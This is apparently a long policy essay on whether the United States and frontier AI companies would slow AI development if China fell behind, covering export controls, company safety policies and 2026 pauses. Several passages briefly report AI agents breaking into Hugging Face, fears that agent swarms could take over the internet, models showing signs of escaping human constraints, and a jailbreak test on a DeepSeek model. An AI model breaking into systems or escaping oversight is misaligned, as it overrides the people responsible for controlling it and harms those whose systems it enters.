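Race framing has never depended much on how close China was, which weakens this case. Zuckerberg used it in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The campaign against SB 1047 used it in 2024, when no Chinese model had yet matched the 18-month-old GPT-4 on Epoch AI's scores. In a November 2026 interview, Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips and that American companies had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should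 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Governments have sometimes cited a rival to justify decisions they had already made. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 showed Trump had been right, according to Transformer. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous July, so R1 can't have caused it. California's governor said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models and took no account of how risky their uses were, a reason that didn't involve China.

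Officials have also used race framing to justify opposite policies. Transformer describes how the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China, while Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, and both said they were trying to win.

Johnson's remarks in September contain a similar clue. He said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." But a voluntary slowdown by every American company would shrink the lead over China as much as a compulsory one. Part of his objection must therefore be to government compulsion, and that part would remain if China stopped. The vice president likewise spoke of working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

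On this evidence, little would change if China merely fell behind. *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), published by Senator Jim Banks's office, quotes Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as wanting to "advance ourselves more ahead". No lead would be big enough to end a race with that aim, which fits the article's word "indefinite". A verified stop would be harder to dismiss, since officials would have to say that China was cheating or would soon start again.

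### Growth, markets, armies and prestige

House Republican leaders said they wanted to act on AI both to harness its potential to improve Americans' lives and to beat China (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). The first reason would remain if China fell behind or stopped. In September Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

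Growth is a better reason to use AI widely than to develop it as fast as possible. Under Parrack's version of pacing, companies would keep selling their current models, so most of the near-term benefit would continue. A government that cared only about growth over the next few years could accept such a cap. It would be less willing if it expected the big gains to come from future models, as Trump's comparison suggests.

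Share prices are more sensitive to a cap, because investors are paying for those future models. Governments notice when markets fall. In April 2025 Trump suspended most of his new tariffs for 90 days after a week of falling share and bond prices. Possible delays to data centers worried investors during the sell-off of November 2026, so a law limiting frontier research would probably cause a bigger fall. An administration would pass such a law only if it accepted the losses or feared something worse.

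Military demand doesn't depend on China alone either. The United States went to war with Iran in 2026 and would have uses for military AI whatever China did. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, which reports that Palantir and Scale AI, two companies with large Pentagon contracts, used the Chinese threat to argue for more. But $1.8 billion is far less than frontier companies spend on research, and an army can adopt existing models for years before it needs better ones. Bessent's military argument, that American companies' lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, would weaken if no new Chinese models appeared.

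Prestige may be the most durable motive, because a president who sees AI dominance as part of his legacy would want more of it even without a close rival. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence" and asked Congress to write the name into law.

Another country could also replace China as the rival. Transformer quotes Bessent warning against allowing "any nation other than the United States" to decide the world's rules for safe AI, which would apply equally to Russia, a Gulf state or France. None of these has developers as strong as China's, so the argument would be less convincing, and Congress could act while its supporters worked to make it persuasive.

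### What governments have done with a lead

In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, finishing in 1967. The Soviet Union built up its own force and passed the American total by 1970.

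There is one good example of a government easing off. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stocks destroyed, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought these weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones, so giving them up would be a small loss. US officials do not think that slowing AI development would be a small loss.

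American governments have treated their lead in AI more like the missiles. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". America's lead under Biden was longest in the months after GPT-4's release. In those months the administration tightened its export controls and issued the order that Trump later revoked, which made companies report safety tests on the largest models but didn't restrict how fast they could build them.

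The Trump administration has given up some of the American lead for the sake of trade. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Fortune (2026) describes a conference three months later at which the speakers were united against China but divided over whether American companies should sell their best technology abroad. A government that really believed the race was a matter of survival would probably not have allowed the chip sales. Sacks would reply that Chinese dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage.

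The government did restrict the deployment of frontier models in the summer of 2026. IFP notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos prompted the restrictions, after a jump in frontier models' hacking ability. China was well behind on Epoch AI's scores at the time, so the restrictions fit the view that a lead allows caution, but they fit at least as well with the view that governments act when a danger becomes visible. The restrictions limited who could use the models and left companies free to build better ones.

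### The accord and the hotline

The US government responded to the break-ins of 2026 with the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. According to Basu, the signatories accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

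The accord doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI, and Gan's model suggests that audits alone would leave them in as much of a hurry as before. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the problem as solved. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Legal force would slow research directly only if an auditor could stop a company from continuing. An auditor who can only report a problem affects the pace through embarrassment and lawsuits.

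The agreements with China don't address the pace of AI development either. At their September summit, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Bessent said in November that the two sides would also compare methods for testing advanced models before release. None of this involves a commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). At that meeting, the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military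 decisions that use AI.

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and the American stockpile of warheads kept growing for four more years. But within seven weeks of that agreement, they also signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. An emergency channel doesn't slow a race, though it may make the next agreement easier to reach.

### Widening the lead in order to spend it

Some people who want AI development to slow would start by slowing China. The United States has about ten times China's AI compute, which IFP thinks gives it a lead of about eight months. Its advantage in making chips is much larger. Feith (2026) told the Senate that IFP estimates Huawei would make only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. China narrows the gap by buying approved chips, smuggling others, renting machines abroad and, possibly, ordering chips from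 foreign factories through companies that hide the real customer.

IFP wants Congress to close these gaps. The MATCH Act would extend controls on chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location, making smugglers easier to catch. IFP estimates that tighter controls could raise the compute advantage above 100 times and add several months to the lead. The AI industry, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, estimates that doing so might add seven more. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years. That looks optimistic, because the controls would have to add at least nine months to the existing eight-month lead and the seven months from stopping distillation.

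IFP thinks companies could then move compute from automating AI research to safety and security work, and to serving customers. How long a US lead would last depends on how much the US slowed and whether China slowed too. The next table shows how many months China would take to catch up, assuming both countries' models would otherwise improve at the same rate.

| American lead at the start | United States stops, China continues | United States at half pace, China at full pace | United States at half pace, China at three quarters |
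|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (IFP's estimate for today) | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 15 months (distillation stopped) | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 24 months (IFP's best case) | 24 | 48 | 96 |

The last column is plausible if part of China's progress comes from American models. All the figures assume that nobody steals a model's weights. Parrack warns that a theft could erase the lead overnight and sees this as another reason for pacing, which would give American companies time to improve their security.

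Parrack also argues that the United States does not need to widen its lead before slowing down, because its real advantage is in compute. With 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, a leading American developer could match that company's research using about 29% of its machines. If it used 57%, it would have twice the Chinese company's research compute and, by Parrack's rule of thumb, would work about 1.4 times as fast, with the rest available for safety and security. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also relies on the tenfold advantage.

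Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies of its own. Suppose it has nine units of compute to China's one, and China uses half of its unit for research. If one American company used the same amount for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment, 17 times China's 0.5. If three American companies each did so, it would have 15 times as much as China. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker.

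Parrack considers three objections. First, China might pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. By Parrack's figures, an American company with more than a ninth of American compute would still have more than all of China. The largest companies probably have that much, but smaller ones may not. Second, export controls might fail after the United States had slowed. This objection is more serious, since the whole argument rests on compute and Washington approved the H200 sales. Third, the United States might misjudge its lead and find itself behind. A company three months behind that worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would catch up in a little over three months, but this wouldn't hold if AI had begun to speed up the new leader's research sharply.

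### What would make a government spend it

Parrack and IFP show that the United States could slow down, but they don't show that it would. IFP's proposal is weakest here, because if Congress passed the chip bills and did nothing else, the companies would have a longer lead and the same reasons to compete with one another. Anthropic, which supports both a longer lead and a slower pace, expects a lead to make safety talks with China more likely to succeed. But the missiles of the 1960s and Sullivan's speech suggest that governments with a long lead often decide they need a longer one.

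An executive order would be a weak commitment. Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months. A law is harder to undo, and Congress could put a limit on frontier research in the same bill as the new export controls. Members who want to beat China and members who fear AI would each get something, and neither group could easily repeal the other's part alone. But such a bill seems to have little support, since the House leadership rejects a moratorium.

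IFP suggests setting the condition in advance. The government would decide which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and compute to other work. Politicians who doubt that AI will reach the threshold lose nothing by agreeing to this "if-then" rule, so it is easier to pass than a limit today. But IFP would rely on incentives, and a company whose AI was about to build its own successor would need a very large incentive to stop. The rule also doesn't depend on the size of the lead, which is an advantage because estimates of the lead run from a few months to a year and both sides would dispute any trigger based on it.

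The strongest commitment would be a treaty, because another country could punish America for breaking it. But the United States has left arms treaties when it no longer wanted them, as it did in 2002 with the one limiting missile defenses. China would also have to want a treaty.

### Would China slow if the United States did?

Beijing's stated aims give it little reason to match American speed. Its main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, focuses on using AI across the economy, with a target of over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and the government hasn't moved to gather the country's compute into one project. The economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that most of the government's influential advisers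 doubt AGI is imminent, and that China's leaders have never made it a national target.

This evidence has weakened since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025, before Kimi K3. China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, includes a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. Chinese companies may also be racing even if the government isn't. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI all say they want to build general AI, though Z.AI had raised only about $2 billion by early 2026, compared with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI.

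If the United States slowed, China would continue adopting AI, because Beijing wants it for economic reasons, but its frontier research would probably slow somewhat, since some of it depends on copying American models and techniques. *America First* makes this point about open models in particular, but warns that American companies might slow only their public releases while continuing at nearly the same speed in private. Chinese developers would then have less to copy while American frontier research continued to advance.

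China's companies would also have a chance to take the lead, which some would want very much. Competition at home would push them on, as it does American companies. But Chinese companies have so few advanced chips that they couldn't go much faster than now for at least a few years.

The first official Chinese reaction to the American debate was cool. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI and called for open and inclusive development, according to Qi Xijia's article in the *Global Times*. Experts quoted in the article went further. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to do so "while they keep running". Amodei had made this interpretation easier by asking for both a slower pace and tighter chip controls in the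 same essay. The *Global Times* is a nationalist paper and chooses experts who agree with it, but an official in Beijing offered both proposals together would also have reason to be suspicious.

Other Chinese statements are more receptive to restraint. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay isn't policy, but it shows that a Chinese official can now make the case for restraint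 in public.

American race framing makes it harder to argue for restraint in China. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", undercut people in China who were arguing for guardrails. In Richardson's terms, part of China's effort is a reaction to America's, and an American slowdown would remove some of that reaction.

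The terms of a deal may matter more than either side's opinion of the danger. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Beijing won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", presumably by holding back China's progress, and drop the threat in return for both countries pacing their development. There is a precedent for refusing such an agreement. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control but would have kept its own bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later.

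Widening the American lead to two years would give Washington more to threaten Beijing with, but it would also make Beijing less willing to accept a freeze at current levels. A deal would have to let China narrow the gap in return for slowing down. The United States would therefore give up some of its lead to get China's agreement, as well as using some for safety research. Mast and Johnson would regard such a concession as losing.

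Washington would also need to know that China was complying with any agreement. When the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its program. The treaty had no inspections, and a weapons laboratory is easy to hide. A large data center is harder to hide because it uses so much power. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign compute as they track nuclear material, and wants the two governments to use their new dialogue to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

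## Would the companies ease off?

Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could postpone a training run without waiting for a law, and their leaders have described several conditions under which they would. Few of those conditions concern China alone.

### What a lead over China is supposed to buy

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) is the fullest argument by a frontier company that a longer lead over China would make AI safer. Anthropic reasons that if Chinese models matched or nearly matched American ones, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without careful safety testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter chip controls and an end to distillation.

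The paper's safety evidence is mostly about Chinese companies' practices. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies become less careful when a Chinese competitor is close.

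Anthropic also does not propose using the lead to develop AI more slowly. In the scenario it hopes for, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, so nobody is using it up by going slower. Democracies use the time to write rules for AI, sell American systems abroad and improve their cyber defenses. The few companies at the frontier in this scenario are all American, and they would have the same reasons to rush out new models that Anthropic associates with a close race against China.

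Amodei made a similar argument in an earlier ChinaTalk interview, saying that if the two countries were neck and neck at every stage, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models turns into military domination, and how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

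### Amodei's change of mind

Four months after the May paper, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that as recently as January, Amodei had thought this fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. In his September 12 essay, Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to advance much faster by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

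Neither reason concerns China's position. Amodei became more willing to slow down while China was catching up. Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap with American models two months earlier.

The essay proposed three steps, not necessarily in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

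Anthropic committed to working with the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and had begun by November. Puel says this was the first time an AI laboratory had promised to act alone, but calls the measures modest. Evaluators make a slowdown easier to verify but don't themselves slow development.

Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, he says, and an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. So even the frontier executive who has argued most publicly for slowing down has in mind a delay of a year or two, with training continuing throughout.

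Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay on the day it appeared, according to Puel. OpenAI had been less receptive in June, when Anthropic first suggested that the world should have the option to slow or pause. In a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. A company that holds that view can support a slowdown in principle and still wait for the US government to arrange one.

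Musk had already signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 that asked every AI laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. According to Lawfare, no laboratory paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

### Promises with conditions attached

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to stop even if nobody else did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

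Anthropic dropped the promise that month when it rewrote the policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic didn't name a competitor, but on Epoch AI's scores the close race that winter was among American companies.

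Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. These apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

One of the commitments applies if Anthropic is ahead. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay its work as needed to make that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

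Anthropic doesn't say how long a significant lead is. Suppose it means three months and the nearest competitor is five months behind. If that competitor kept going at full speed, Anthropic would hold back for at most two months. If the competitor were two months behind, Anthropic wouldn't have to hold back at all. Competitors from any country count, so this commitment wouldn't take effect if China stopped while OpenAI or Google was close behind.

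Another commitment applies if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can show strong safety measures. Anthropic would then delay its own work until it had matched or exceeded those measures. A Chinese stop would matter more here, because a single Chinese company that was close to having such a model and had published no safety tests could keep the commitment from ever applying. If China stopped, or fell so far behind that no Chinese company would have such a model soon, only the remaining companies would have to meet the condition, and most of them are American.

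In both cases Anthropic judges its own argument about risk, although outside reviewers examine the risk reports it publishes. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarized a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic already has a highly capable model by its own definition, and whether it has to wait depends on the size of its lead.

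OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, allows it to loosen its rules if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote in April 2025, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the danger. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

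That clause lets OpenAI loosen its rules but doesn't require it to slow down if a competitor stops or becomes more careful. Still, a Chinese company may be the most likely to trigger the clause, because Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. If Chinese companies stopped, OpenAI would have one less possible reason to relax its rules.

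OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggests this might apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise covers a rival that is ahead, not one that has fallen behind, and OpenAI would be much more likely to think that Anthropic or Google shares its values than that a Chinese company does. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause, although some forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's researchers within about a year.

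The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a reservation similar to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind wrote that some protections do society little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might therefore depend on what other organizations do.

| Commitment | Condition | What the company would do | Effect if only China stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when ahead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can show the risk is contained, or the lead is gone | None while an American competitor is close |
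| Anthropic, when others are careful | Every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | Match them, delaying if necessary | Condition easier to meet |
| OpenAI's framework | A developer releases a high-risk system without safeguards | Possibly loosen its own rules | One less reason to loosen |
| OpenAI's charter | A project with similar values is close to AGI | Stop competing and help | Probably none |
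| Google DeepMind's framework | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Possibly not adopt some itself | Fewer developers to wait for |

None of these companies has promised in writing to stop if all the others stop. Anthropic came closest in June 2026, when it called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or pause AI development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Lawfare reported that Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would have to include "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier", in more than one country. Anthropic said it would help build the systems for a credible pause but didn't promise to join one. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country took part. If China stopped, that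 would meet only part of his condition, because the American companies would still have to agree among themselves.

### What made them slow down

Companies slowed down in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused in July and August, after the Hugging Face break-in and then wider worries about its models' alignment, and didn't attribute either pause to a rival's position. It also cancelled a release. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought safety problems had also delayed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn.

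These pauses were also improvised. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) was more deliberate. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident or concern prompted it, and that Amodei wanted the company to meet "a higher standard of safety".

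Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Based on the number of signatures on July's employee letter, the company had about 5,400 staff at the time, so 100 people would be roughly 2% of them, though a larger share of the researchers. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its safeguards caught up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

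The next table adds the change to Anthropic's policy in February to these decisions.

| Date (2026) | Company | Decision | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause alone | Competitors' behavior |
| July | OpenAI | Paused training | An incident, the Hugging Face break-in |
| August | OpenAI | Paused its most advanced models | Possible alignment problems |
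| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | A higher safety standard |
| November | Anthropic | Held back general release of new frontier models | Safeguards not keeping up |
| November | Anthropic | Introduced a 14-day wait before research use | An experiment with slower self-improvement |

Companies gave competitors as the main reason for only one decision, which loosened a restraint. They may prefer to credit their principles when they slow down and blame competitors when they break a promise. But OpenAI's July pause came while China was gaining, so a weaker China can't have prompted it.

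### How much a six-week delay slows progress

The six-week delay probably has little effect on the pace, although Amodei called it "very substantial". In the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland reports, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's engineers can improve algorithms and run experiments with existing models while the large run waits, so the run can use better methods when it begins.

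The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up, because its best new models help build later ones and each wait postpones that help. The AI Futures Project estimates that a permanent 14-day wait would delay the arrival of AI that can fully automate AI research by a median of about two weeks, and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The second delay is presumably longer because more generations of models come first, each with its own wait.

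Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. By the same model, that would delay full research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI system, though companies would have an incentive to avoid waiting each time.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining its latest models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The delay would then be part of a normal training cycle. A third commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could also say whether the company had changed its plans, which is a good reason to want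 them there.

### Does the delay show that a leader eases off?

RogerDearnaley suggests that China's troubles help to explain Anthropic's decision. On this view, American companies had made distillation much harder, Chinese companies were starting to fall behind, and AI had begun to speed up American research, so the leaders worried less about China and could go slower. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 11 days after the new chip rule took effect, which is consistent with this explanation.

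The explanation is plausible but has little direct support. China had not stopped, and by Raschka's count its best open-weight model was only about two months behind in early November, when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining. When Amodei explains why six weeks is a lot, he gives the gap between American companies first and mentions the gap with China in brackets. If Chinese weakness had made the delay possible, he would probably have said so, because it would strengthen his case to Congress for tighter export controls.

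Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. So the lead may have made the delay possible even if it didn't prompt it. Six weeks is too short to show whether the lead prompted the delay or only allowed it, because almost any lead over China would leave room for a delay of that length.

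The strongest reason to doubt that Anthropic would ease off much further is that it still rejects a halt. Amodei cites the threat from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely. A verified Chinese stop would remove most of the threat but leave the other reasons. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop work if it ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible. By this account, evidence about alignment could halt the company more easily than anything China did.

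This also limits Anthropic's commitment for when it is ahead. The company would wait only until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk. An optimistic company could find a convincing argument early and continue at full speed with two years of its lead left. The AI Futures Project prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, which don't depend on how persuasive a company finds its own argument.

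### Leading in order to pull others up

Anthropic also has a reason to stay ahead that doesn't depend on China. Amodei calls it the "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice can use competition to spread it. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says this works better for the leading company, because it can do more to raise the others' standards, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

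The approach has had some success. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. But companies can copy each other's loopholes as well as their restraint. OpenAI adopted its clause about careless competitors in 2025, and ten months later Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if it had to do so alone.

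Mowshowitz thinks the bargain is poor because Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, encourages others to run both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission, in a footnote, that the method works to some extent for a company in second place. If so, only the extra influence that comes from being first can justify the extra speed. He has a smaller worry that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices whether or not those practices matter to them, and give competitors a false impression.

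Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does this, but says it doesn't always.

RogerDearnaley's comment illustrates the argument for staying in the race with hypothetical numbers. Suppose hurried AI development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first, and a 60% chance if any other company does. If Anthropic left, the chance would be 60%. If it stayed and had a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall chance would be about 67%, so by this argument it should stay.

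The result depends on whether Anthropic's presence makes the others hurry. If its presence lowered their chance of success from 60% to 50%, the overall chance would be 60% whether Anthropic stayed or left. This is a serious possibility, since Amodei has admitted that a leader speeds up the field. Every company can do the same calculation with itself as the careful one, and Lawfare argues that this is why each concludes that it should keep going.

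If China alone stopped, Anthropic might be slightly more likely to finish first, but OpenAI and Google would still be racing and the calculation would hardly change. If every other company stopped, Anthropic would be choosing between an 80% chance now and perhaps a 90% chance after a few more years of safety work. It would have a good reason to wait, unless it considered the delay very harmful.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how long such a wait should be. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown in the United States alone could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, far longer than any American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Amodei is right, Anthropic and its domestic competitors could take the year or two they need without China's help, provided they could agree with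 one another. If Lifland is right, a verified Chinese stop would matter much more, because American companies could then go slowly for as long as the work took. They would still have to choose to, and so far only Anthropic has committed to any kind of waiting period.

Anthropic may soon clarify its own plans. In October it promised a policy framework on the pace of AI research, due by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). It also expects to start pretraining its next model in January.
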